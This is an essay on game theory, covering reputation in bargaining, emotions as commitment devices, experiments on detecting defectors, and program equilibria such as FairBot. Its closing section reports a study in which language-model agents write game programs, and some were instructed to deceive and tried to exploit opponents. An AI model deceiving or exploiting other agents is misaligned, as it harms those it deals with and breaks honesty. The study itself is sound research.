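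A small difference in reputation can decide the outcome. Suppose there is still a 5 per cent chance that A is obstinate, but only a 1 per cent chance that B is. B would need 23 years to convince A that he is obstinate, while she would need only 15 to convince him. In equilibrium, B makes up the difference by conceding at the very start with a probability of 80 per cent, so that holding out is as convincing from him as it is from her. An ordinary A, who isn't obstinate, benefits from B's suspicion that she might be. She now expects 5.6 sacks, and B expects 4.

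A can also benefit by asking for less. Suppose each again thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is obstinate, and A demands 5.5 sacks while B still demands six. The formula now gives a concession rate of 0.3 for ordinary people who make A's demand and 0.27 for those who make B's. As both hold out, B becomes convinced that A is obstinate faster than she becomes convinced that he is, so he has to concede at the start 28 per cent of the time. She averages 4.4 sacks instead of 4, provided people think an obstinate demand for 5.5 sacks is as likely as one for six.

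When bargainers can imitate many different obstinate types, this competition to be believed limits how much they demand. Abreu and Gul show that if obstinate types are also extremely rare, the delay disappears and the shares depend only on patience. If A's discount rate is 5 per cent and B's is 10 per cent, A gets two thirds and B one third. If B demanded more, he would build his reputation more slowly than A builds hers, and because obstinate types are so rare, he would almost certainly have to concede at once.

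This result shouldn't encourage real bargainers too much, because it holds only if obstinate people are rare and the bargainers share an understanding of how common each kind is. In the example with the 5 per cent suspicion, where the only obstinate demand anyone can imitate is for six sacks, making obstinate people rarer on both sides would not shorten the typical delay, because A and B would still each concede at a rate of 0.2.

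### In the laboratory

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested whether people behave like this. Subjects bargained in Abreu and Gul's setting, and some sessions included obstinate types who stuck to a fixed demand. Subjects did imitate these types, as the theory predicts. Some instead made the modest demand compatible with the obstinate one, which amounts to giving in from the start.

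Subjects also made aggressive demands more often, and held out longer, than the theory predicts. In the model, an ordinary person who holds out does as well as one who concedes, so the extra delay may reduce that person's payoff only slightly while considerably reducing the pair's combined payoff. Some subjects may also have arrived already obstinate, or suspecting that others were. Experimenters can add obstinate opponents to a session, but they can't remove suspicions that subjects bring with them.

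Experimenters later gave bargainers an outside option, which they could take instead of waiting for an agreement. In theory, this should discourage ordinary people from pretending to be obstinate, because doing so may drive the other side away. The option did reduce pretending and bring agreements sooner, but only when subjects shared a belief about what counted as an obstinate demand. Subjects also took the option too often, apparently because they cared about fairness, so bargaining was no more efficient than without the option.

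### What full transparency would change

We can compare suspicion with transparency by recalculating two of these examples for people whose dispositions are common knowledge. In the table, a committed owner always fights, and a committed farmer never accepts less than six sacks. The owner's payoffs are Selten's, so they count price wars as losses even for an owner who always fights. We assume that two transparent ordinary farmers split the sacks evenly.

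| | Committed | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chain, transparent | 100 | 40 |
| Owner of the chain, under a 10 per cent suspicion | 89.4 | 91 |
| Farmer dividing 10 sacks, transparent | 5.7 | 4.95 |
| Farmer dividing 10 sacks, under a 5 per cent suspicion | 3.96 | 4 |

Under suspicion, the ordinary person does slightly better than the committed one in both cases, which fits Parfit's view that it is better to seem a threat-fulfiller than to be one. An owner who always fights must fight even in the last few towns, where an ordinary owner might share. Becoming a threat-fulfiller is worth 60 to the owner of the chain if others can check, but it gains a person nothing if others already suspect her of being one and can't check.

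Transparency would hurt the ordinary owner badly, because her 91 depends entirely on the traders' doubts. The ordinary farmer would gain from transparency. He can profit from seeming obstinate, but so can everyone he bargains with, and he loses more from the delay as they try to outwait each other than he gains from the pretence. If both sides could see that neither was obstinate, they would have no reason to wait.

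Two obstinate farmers would be no better off. They could see at once that they would never agree, and the grain would stay where it was.

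## 1987 to the present: Can people read dispositions, and do readable ones pay?

A disposition to fight every time helps the owner of Selten's chain only if the traders can see that she has it. Parfit met this condition by imagining people with lie detectors. In 1987 two American economists, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, suggested that people already have a rougher substitute, because some emotions both commit a person to an act and show in the face.

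### Anger and guilt as commitments

Suppose B steals a sack of A's grain, and A would lose two more getting it back. If A cares only about grain, she will let it go, so B can rob her safely. If theft makes her furious, she will go after him anyway, and if B knows about her temper, he will leave her grain alone.

Hirshleifer set out the idea that emotions can make threats and promises credible in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Anger does this for threats, and guilt can do it for promises. If A would feel guilty enough about cheating, others can trust her even when she would gain by it, as Collins explains in *Emotions*. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust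 one another. Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extended the argument to love, sympathy and jealousy. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace it back to Schelling, whose analysis of commitment they call an accidental theory of the emotions.

MacIntosh's rational agent changes her aims because she sees an advantage in doing so, but nobody acquires a temper that way. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) looks for a Darwinian explanation of why people have emotions they can't control. On Frank and Hirshleifer's account, such emotions are useful because people can't control them. If A could calm herself at will after B refused, she would, and B would know it.

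This also weakens one of B's defences. He can refuse anyone who took on a desire for revenge in order to influence him, but A didn't take on her temper for that reason. She may have inherited it because it helped her ancestors have more children, and she has never planned to use it on B.

An angry person differs somewhat from Parfit's threat-fulfiller, since she may retaliate without having threatened anyone and may not carry out a threat once she has cooled down. But making a threat may affect how angry she gets. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which spoken threats interact with beliefs and emotions, and can have dramatic effects where standard analyses predict none. This could happen if A demands six sacks, expects to get them, and is therefore angrier at a refusal than she would have been if she had never asked. Her demand would then help create the disposition to retaliate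 that makes her threat credible.

### What keeps the display honest

If looking angry were enough to make B give way, A would do best to look angry while staying calm. Collins quotes Richard Nixon describing his "Madman Theory", a plan to make the North Vietnamese believe that he might do anything to end the war. Nixon was bluffing, since he could explain his supposed madness to an aide as a theory.

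Anger stays convincing only if people who don't feel it find it hard to imitate. Frank and Hirshleifer argue that the same emotion drives both the act and the display, so it is hard to have one without the other. B must also see A's anger before deciding whether to refuse. Otherwise the anger can't deter B, just as the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* couldn't deter an attack while it was secret.

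Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, describe a problem with this answer. Making the display harder for selfish people doesn't remove the reward for faking it. A mutant that could fake the display as easily as honest people produce it would prosper and its descendants would spread. They also cite theoretical work in which guilt fails to keep out unconditional defectors even when people can predict one another's choices. The same work suggests that a continuing arms race between deceivers and sceptics could leave a population with frequent cooperation and rare exploitation.

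*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* considers the race between the ability to read other people's minds and the ability to manipulate them. Each may have to keep improving just to stay level with the other, or one may pull ahead.

### Which tastes would spread?

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way of modelling this, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In it, people choose whatever they prefer, but their preferences spread according to the material payoffs their choices bring. A may prefer revenge to grain, but how many children she can feed depends on how much grain she has. The approach therefore separates what a person wants from how well she does, whereas MacIntosh's theory combines them.

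In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) asks why people retaliate after the damage is done. The answer depends on whether others can see who is disposed to retaliate.

In the ultimatum game, one farmer proposes how to divide 10 sacks with another, offering at least one. If the other farmer refuses, neither gets anything. Ordinary farmers accept any offer, but proud farmers dislike mean offers so much that they refuse anything below four sacks. Both kinds behave the same way as proposers.

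If everyone can see who is proud, proposers offer four sacks to proud farmers and one to ordinary farmers. Proud farmers get three extra sacks and never lose anything by being proud, so pride spreads.

Now suppose nobody can see it. An offer of four leaves the proposer with six for certain. An offer of one leaves nine, but only if the other farmer is ordinary. If a share s of farmers are proud, the mean offer is better for the proposer when

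9 × (1 − s) > 6,

which means when s is below one third.

| | A proud farmer gets | An ordinary farmer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can see who is proud | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody can see, and under a third are proud | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody can see, and over a third are proud | 4 | 4 |

While hidden pride is rare, a proud farmer loses a sack each time. Once it is common, everyone gets better offers, and ordinary farmers benefit as much as proud ones. If a careless proposer occasionally offers one sack anyway, proud farmers do slightly worse than ordinary ones. Their share of the population then drifts down to a third, low offers return, and pride dies out.

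The same example shows the effect of faking. Suppose 10 per cent of the village are proud, and four out of five proud farmers flush visibly before they hear an offer. If nobody else flushes, proposers offer four sacks to anyone who does. A proud farmer then averages 3.2 sacks and an ordinary one gets 1. An ordinary farmer who can flush at will gets four every time, so these fakers spread. Once they make up more than 16 per cent of the village, fewer than a third of the farmers who flush are proud. Proposers then offer everyone one sack, and the proud farmers get nothing.

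"Evolution of Preferences" (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, compared different degrees of visibility. In its model, randomly matched people play a game, and an outcome is stable if a few newcomers with other preferences could not do better and spread. If people can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that two people using the same strategy could not both get more. If they can't, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium in the material payoffs, so people behave as if they cared only about those payoffs.

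The result about visible preferences implies that some people who carry out their threats can do worse than others. In a village where threats regularly ended in burnt barns, newcomers who could recognise one another and left one another's barns alone would have more grain than their neighbours.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that these conclusions mostly hold when people see almost everything or almost nothing, except that even a very small chance of recognition can upset an otherwise stable but inefficient equilibrium. Suppose farmers get 5 sacks each by working alone and 6 each by digging a channel together, but someone who turns up to dig alone gets nothing. A village where everyone works alone could stay that way for ever. Now suppose a few newcomers arrive, and any two of them who meet have a one per cent chance of recognising each other with certainty. If they dig together when that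 happens and otherwise work alone, they never do worse than their neighbours and sometimes do better.

*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on recognition being certain. If the sign is almost uninformative, the equilibrium is stable however often the sign appears. In the channel example, digging gains a newcomer one sack or loses her five, so she has to be more than 83 per cent sure of her partner. A faint sign can't make her that sure when nearly everyone she meets is an ordinary farmer. People are translucent whether others occasionally recognise them with certainty or constantly see faint signs. Occasional certainty helps a newcomer more, but faces probably give only faint signs.

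*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) applies similar reasoning to overconfidence and to caring about other people's payoffs, and also allows for preferences that people observe imperfectly. But the economist Larry Samuelson had already pointed out a deeper problem in 2001, which is that models of this kind assume people can see one another's preferences, when a theory of evolution ought to explain that ability. Until a theory does, the best evidence on whether people can read one another's preferences comes from observing them as they try.

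### Guessing who will defect

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the classic experiment in 1993. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs had the same proportions as in Gauthier's example: two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator got $3 while the cooperator got nothing. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative. Each player predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were right more often than would be expected by chance.

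Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies with students and combined the results with those of the original study and two earlier replications, one by Jeannette Brosig and one by Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation when the other player will cooperate, divided by the odds that he predicts it when the other player will defect. A ratio of 1 means players can't tell cooperators from defectors. The last column below, which isn't from the paper, converts each ratio into the reliability of a single reading, assuming that people read cooperators and defectors equally well.

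| | Participants | Odds ratio | Equivalent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 2.58 | 62% |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 60 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 84 | 2.19 | 60% |
| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 158 | 4.00 | 67% |
| All six studies combined | 702 | 2.19 | 60% |

People seem to be translucent, but only just. The confidence interval for the combined figure runs from about 54 to 65 per cent. With the same payoffs, if Gauthier's constrained maximizers made up half the population, they needed readings that were right more than 75 per cent of the time.

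The measured figure may be somewhat too low, because Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly said they would defect, whom everyone read correctly. They also found some evidence that people were more confident when they were right, so acting only on confident readings could do better than 60 per cent. But the results of the six studies varied a good deal. The first of the new ones found no effect, perhaps because it used the largest groups, with three or four people sharing 25 minutes of talk.

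Manson and colleagues, using a different design, had found no accuracy above chance. They brought together 105 students in groups of three strangers and let them chat for 10 minutes, without mentioning that a game would follow. Each student then chose, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or give it to that person, in which case the experimenters doubled it. About two thirds of the choices were cooperative. The students guessed how the others had treated them and were right 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given about 108.

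The students mostly assumed that others would do as they did. In 87 per cent of cases, a student's guess about what another would do matched her own choice towards that person. After controlling for this, the researchers found that students were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a scale of callous and manipulative traits. The evolutionary objection predicts convincing fakers of this kind.

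The two designs match different moments in bargaining. When A demands six sacks, B knows what is at stake and can watch her face with that in mind, as the players could in the announced games. But he probably had only small talk to go on when he was deciding whether to share a barn with her. If people can't spot a bad partner in small talk, B's simplest defence, avoiding threat-fulfillers, will often fail.

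It isn't clear what the successful guessers were looking at. Other researchers had reported that people who crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands and faces were less generous afterwards. Manson and colleagues counted these movements and found that they predicted neither what people did nor what others expected of them. But in an experiment that Reed and DeScioli review, researchers filmed people talking before a Prisoner's Dilemma, coded their facial movements, and found that those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not the smiles looked genuine.

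But the people they smiled at were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. They may have distrusted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. A visible cooperator can attract exploitation unless she can also recognise the exploiter, which is why Gauthier's constrained maximizers cooperate only with their own kind. A visible threat-fulfiller doesn't have this problem, since B can profit from knowing that she will burn the barn only by giving in or avoiding her.

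### Angry faces

In the experiments with obstinate bargainers, subjects could judge how stubborn someone was only from demands and refusals. Reed, DeScioli and Steven Pinker (2014) let their subjects see a face in an online ultimatum game with one dollar to divide. Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand and a short video, supposedly from the responder. The video actually showed a trained actress looking either angry or neutral, and the demand was preset at either half of the money or at least 70 per cent.

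Proposers offered more on average when the responder looked angry while demanding 70 per cent, but her expression made no difference when she demanded half. Reed and DeScioli point out that many responders refuse less than half, so that demand was already believable. If anger had simply intimidated proposers or made them feel guilty, it should have raised their offers in both cases. Instead, it seems to have made an implausible threat more believable.

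Ellsberg's formula shows how likely a refusal had to seem for the angry face to work. A proposer who meets the demand keeps 30 cents. One who offers an even split keeps 50 cents if the responder accepts and nothing if she refuses. The critical risk is therefore (50 − 30) / 50, or 40 per cent. A proposer who cares only about money should give in only if he thinks the chance that she will refuse an even split is above 40 per cent.

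This result is good evidence that people treat anger as a sign that someone will carry out a threat, but it doesn't show that they are right to. The actress was angry on instruction and proposers believed her, whereas Frank and Hirshleifer's theory requires anger to be difficult to fake. She may have made herself really angry, as good actors can, but a bargainer could learn to do the same and calm down before deciding.

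Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson compared threats with promises in "Promises, Threats and Fairness" (2004). One player could invest in a joint project and then had to bargain with a partner over the proceeds. Because the investor had already spent the money, the partner could offer very little. Both the partner's promises to share fairly and the investor's threats to refuse a poor offer reduced this problem. Investors relied on their own threats as much as on their partners' promises, although the promises were more credible.

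Threats are harder to read partly because the people who would carry them out may be rare, whereas most players in the cooperation experiment by Manson and colleagues cooperated. Suppose only one in ten of those who demand B's grain would really burn the barn, and B reads either kind correctly 60 per cent of the time. If A looks serious to him, the chance that she is serious rises only from 10 per cent to 14. He should then give up at most about 1.4 sacks to save the barn, compared with one sack if he couldn't read her at all. He should hand over six only if his readings are right more than 93 per cent of the time.

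The stakes in the experiments were also tiny. A responder who refuses an even split of a dollar loses 50 cents, while A would lose all the food she has. Reed and DeScioli argue that emotions generally depend on what a person stands to gain or lose. A starving person, for example, feels less fear when hunting a dangerous animal. If anger works this way, it should fade when acting on it would be ruinous, and B could learn to discount it when A threatens to burn 10 sacks of her own. Anger would then make threats credible when the losses are small, but not the threats that concerned Parfit and Kavka. If anger doesn't fade, it can ruin people whose threats fail.

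Predictions about threats are also harder to check, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. Every player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has to choose, so experimenters can check every guess about what a player will do. But when a proposer gives in to someone with an angry face, nobody learns what that person would have done if the proposer had refused. To measure how well people recognize threat-fulfillers, experimenters would have to film real bargainers making their own demands, show the films to people with money at stake, and record what the bargainers did when someone refused.

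## 1984 to 2026: Players whose programs can read each other

People who talk before a Prisoner's Dilemma can tell cooperators from defectors only about 60 per cent of the time. Computer programs could do far better if they had each other's source code, the written instructions that determine what a program does. The economist R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) each described a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that receive each other's code before they act. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) extended the idea to other games.

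In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and chooses an act on the player's behalf. The players then get the usual payoffs for those acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

Submitting a program meets Binmore's demand that a power to bind oneself, and to prove it to others, should appear in the game as a move. Once submitted, the program runs as written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that Binmore had considered players who exchange their code before a game, but still thought it irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

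### The copy-matching program

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all arrived at essentially the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz traces it to John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

Suppose A and B each submit this program to decide whether to clear the other's ditch. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each farmer gets 2/3. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program defects, so A gets 1/3 if her program also defects and 0 if it cooperates. The same is true of B, so the pair is an equilibrium. A can no longer get 1 by breaking the agreement while B keeps it, as she could in the original game, because a program that broke it would have a different text.

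Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both farmers submit programs that always defect, neither gains by changing alone, since the other's program would defect anyway. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes this point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where reading code adds a cooperative equilibrium but doesn't remove mutual defection.

The copy-matching program compares texts, so it avoids a problem with commitments that depend on what the other player does. If each farmer commits to doing whatever the other does, they might both clear the ditches or both stay at home. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of acts fits both commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by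 $50. No two prices can satisfy both advertisements. The paper solves this by letting a commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting act or price. This also removes Mintoff's worry that two constrained maximizers might wait for each other.

But exact matching is fragile. In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that an extra space would be enough to make two such programs defect. Rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate" would have the same effect. The farmers could agree on a text in advance, but people who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce identical ones. A program could instead cooperate with any program on a list of approved texts, but its author would have to think of them all beforehand.

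A program that looks for a less exact sign of cooperation can be fooled by an opponent that fakes the sign. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thinks the winning program contained the words and defected anyway. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code proved so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

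### Proving what the other program will do

FairBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues, searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof are sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

It's less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it, which looks like an endless regress. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for writing proofs. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

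1. Let P be the statement that both programs will cooperate.
2. If P has a proof, each program can find it. Each then knows that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so the system can prove that P would be true if it had a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The programs find it and cooperate.

This works even if the farmers write their FairBots in different programming languages. Real programs can't search for ever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the theorem holds for programs that stop after checking every proof up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

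In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to consider a program that defects unless it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate. Given around five minutes to discuss what two copies of the program would do, about 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the search would find no proof and both would defect.

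A program that seems kinder than FairBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof that both defect, both would defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Oesterheld explains that the same logic applies to cooperation and defection. If each program performs an act when, and only when, it finds a proof that the other will perform it, both end up performing that act.

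The consequences for deterrence could be serious. Suppose two governments let programs control their missiles, and each program holds fire unless it can prove that the other side will attack. If each can read the other's code and search long enough for a proof, both attack. The governments would be safer with programs that attack unless they can prove that the other side will hold fire, even though those programs sound much more aggressive.

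Critch and colleagues could not work out what happens when the two designs play each other, but they conjecture that the suspicious program defects while the kind one cooperates.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it would get 1 instead of 2/3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's program did, but still cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues see nothing wrong with exploiting unconditional cooperators, and compare cooperating with one to infecting your friends to repay a cold virus for not making you sicker.

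Proofs may be hard to find in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Searching for a proof by checking every possible text in alphabetical order is also far too slow, though Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try the most promising proofs first.

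### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it. But if two programs each run the other in order to copy its choice, they will go on simulating each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having each program cooperate with a small probability without running the other, and otherwise run the other and copy its choice.

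Suppose the small probability is 5 per cent. When two of these programs meet, A's usually simulates B's, which usually simulates A's, and so on. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so there are 19 simulations on average. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation, and both farmers get 2/3.

If B instead submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates with it 5 per cent of the time and defects the rest. B averages 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1/3, or about 0.37, much less than 2/3. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help him, because A's program defects almost as often as his does. He can't write a program that cooperates only in simulations, because it receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game.

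Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Unlike FairBot, the program can lose to a defector, but only 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't need to analyse the other program's code. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), he shows that it cooperates with proof-based programs like FairBot, so two farmers can cooperate even if they choose different repairs.

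With three players, the method might never finish, because each simulated program would simulate two others 95 per cent of the time, starting an average of 1.9 new simulations. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations can go.

### Fair and unfair equilibria

The programs can enforce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Oesterheld gives an example in which one player cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the other always does. If A is the first player, then with the ditch payoffs A would average 0.8 and B 0.4. B accepts this because A's program will defect if B submits any other program, leaving him with at most 1/3.

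Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, known as a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. Payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their acts independently, at random if they wish, are possible in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least his threat point.

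The proof extends the copy-matching program. Everyone submits the same program, which assigns each player a part in the desired outcome. If one player submits something else, the others' programs hold him to his threat point. He can't gain by deviating, because the outcome already gives him at least that much.

In the harvest example, A's program decides whether to burn the barn, and B's program decides at the same time how many sacks to sign over. A can hold B to 0 by burning the barn. B can't start a fire, so A can guarantee herself at least 10 by leaving the barn alone. Any division of the 20 sacks that gives A at least 10 is therefore possible in equilibrium.

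To get a particular division, both farmers submit the same program, which has two instructions. If the two programs match, B's signs over the agreed number of sacks and A's leaves the barn alone. If they don't match, B's signs over nothing and A's burns the barn.

| Sacks B signs over | A gets | B gets | Most A could get with another program | Most B could get with another program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
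| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 19 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The extortionate divisions are just as stable as the even one, and the outcome needn't be efficient. The text could have B sign over six sacks and A still burn the barn a quarter of the time. A would then average 12 sacks and B 3, and neither could do better by deviating alone.

Backward induction ruled out A's threat in the original game because she would not burn the barn after a refusal. Her program is a threat-fulfiller that would burn it, and B can read this in its code, so the equilibrium with the successful threat returns. B could instead submit a threat-ignorer, a program that signs over nothing whatever A's program is. A's best reply is then to leave the barn alone, and both keep 10. The farmers' ability to read each other's programs doesn't determine which of these equilibria to expect.

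Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger theorem for two players. They describe commitments as devices, which could be programs, contracts or agents such as lawyers. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with each other. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, even though they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

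Their theorem also covers outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices. Suppose two people can each fight over something or give it up. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that person gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. They do best by tossing a coin to decide who fights, which gives them 5 each on average. If each randomised independently, they could get at most about 3.1 each.

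The two players can toss the coin themselves. They first sign a contract that gives the prize to one of them if their numbers match and to the other if they don't. Each then puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't influence the odds.

Kalai and colleagues call these commitments voluntary because each player can choose to play the original game without committing. This doesn't protect B much, because A's device can burn the barn if he declines to commit. The device can detect that B hasn't submitted the required device, though not whether he means to sign or refuse.

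They also acknowledge that the players would need to coordinate on one of the many equilibria, and suggest that they talk first. Talking helps when both sides want a sale and only have to sign the same contract, but it's less clear that it would help A and B, who want different contracts. Barasz and colleagues make a similar point about proof-based programs, which can turn other games into bargaining problems without solving them. This problem is the starting point for research on commitment races and on safe Pareto improvements, which try to make conflicts less harmful without changing who gains from them.

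### Who submits first

Schelling's buyer wins by committing himself before the seller does. If A and B submit programs simultaneously, neither can commit first. Each program can respond to the other, but neither player can choose a program after seeing the other's, so A can't commit to a threat and leave B to choose his best response to it.

If A submits her program first, she can. It might burn the barn unless B's program signs over nine sacks. B reads it and submits a program that signs, because he would rather have one sack than none. If B goes first, he can submit a program that never signs. A then leaves the barn alone. Going first is worth nine sacks to either of them:

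| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A submits first | 19 | 1 |
| B submits first | 10 | 10 |

Simultaneous submission removes this advantage but makes a clash possible. If A expects B to give in and B expects A to make no threat, A may submit the program that burns the barn and B may submit the one that never signs. The programs can read each other's code, but each still does what its author wrote, so both players end up with nothing.

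With the ditches, going first can be harmless. Oesterheld points out that the simple program that runs the other program and copies its choice works well if its author submits it first. If A does this, B can choose between 2/3 each and 1/3 each, so he submits a program that cooperates. Committing early leaves A better off than mutual defection would, whereas in the barn he loses nine sacks by doing so.

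Oesterheld thinks institutions are somewhat like programs, because others can read their laws and constitutions. He gives the example of a government's policy of not negotiating with terrorists, which is in some sense part of the country's source code. A government with this policy is a threat-ignorer, and the policy works best if potential hostage-takers learn about it before they commit themselves.

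### Players who are only translucent

People and governments usually see only part of what others intend. Halpern and Pass model this by letting a player believe that if she changed her strategy, the other player might change his too.

Suppose A and B both intend to clear the other's ditch, and A considers staying at home. *Translucent Players* describes someone who believes that the other player would detect such a change with a certain probability, here called α, and respond to it. If B would stay at home whenever he detected A's change of mind, she can expect

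(1 − α) × 1 + α × 1/3 = 1 − 2α/3

from breaking the agreement. She gets 2/3 by keeping it, so she should keep it if α is more than one half. She needs no disposition to act against her own interests, because on these beliefs clearing the ditch is the better choice for her.

This doesn't help A with her threat. Halpern and Pass consider rational players who each believe that the others would stay rational even if he or she changed strategy. In the version of the harvest game where the farmers act simultaneously, burning the barn always gives A nothing and leaving it alone gives her at least 10, so a rational A never burns it. B can count on this whatever he does, so he keeps his sacks. Translucency can support cooperation between such players, but to extort B, A needs a program or disposition that would make her burn the barn against her interests.

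### Language models as readers and authors

Large language models can read and write code, so researchers have begun to use them as players. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters, which judge what an opponent's code means without proving anything about it. This would make program games more practical, but a misreading could break an agreement or set off a punishment.

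Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well models read code. They took 239 programs that people had written to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the answers by running the programs. To stop the models from relying on descriptive names such as "tit for tat", they also tested versions with the comments and class names removed, and versions with every name replaced by a random string.

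| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Scrambling the names made little difference, so the best models were mostly following the logic of the code. They found programs that act at random harder to predict. These scores look much better than the 60 per cent that people achieve when reading strangers, but the tasks are very different. B would also need to know what A's program does after a refusal, and the program's behaviour towards someone who always cooperates may reveal little about that.

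In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi-K2 write the programs. Two agents played 10 matches, and each could rewrite its program between matches after reading the opponent's previous one. During a match, the programs also received each other's current code. The researchers ran every pairing 10 times in two games, a 10-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, which lowers the owner's score.

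Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. All three groups did best against the cooperative agents but took only moderate advantage of them. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints much, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

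The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. About 90 per cent of the agents' later strategies still showed some response to the opponent's previous program, but the agents increasingly adapted by rewriting their programs between matches and by responding to earlier moves within a match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Their cooperation may therefore owe more to repetition than to reading code, and a farmer who is threatened only once can't rely on repetition.

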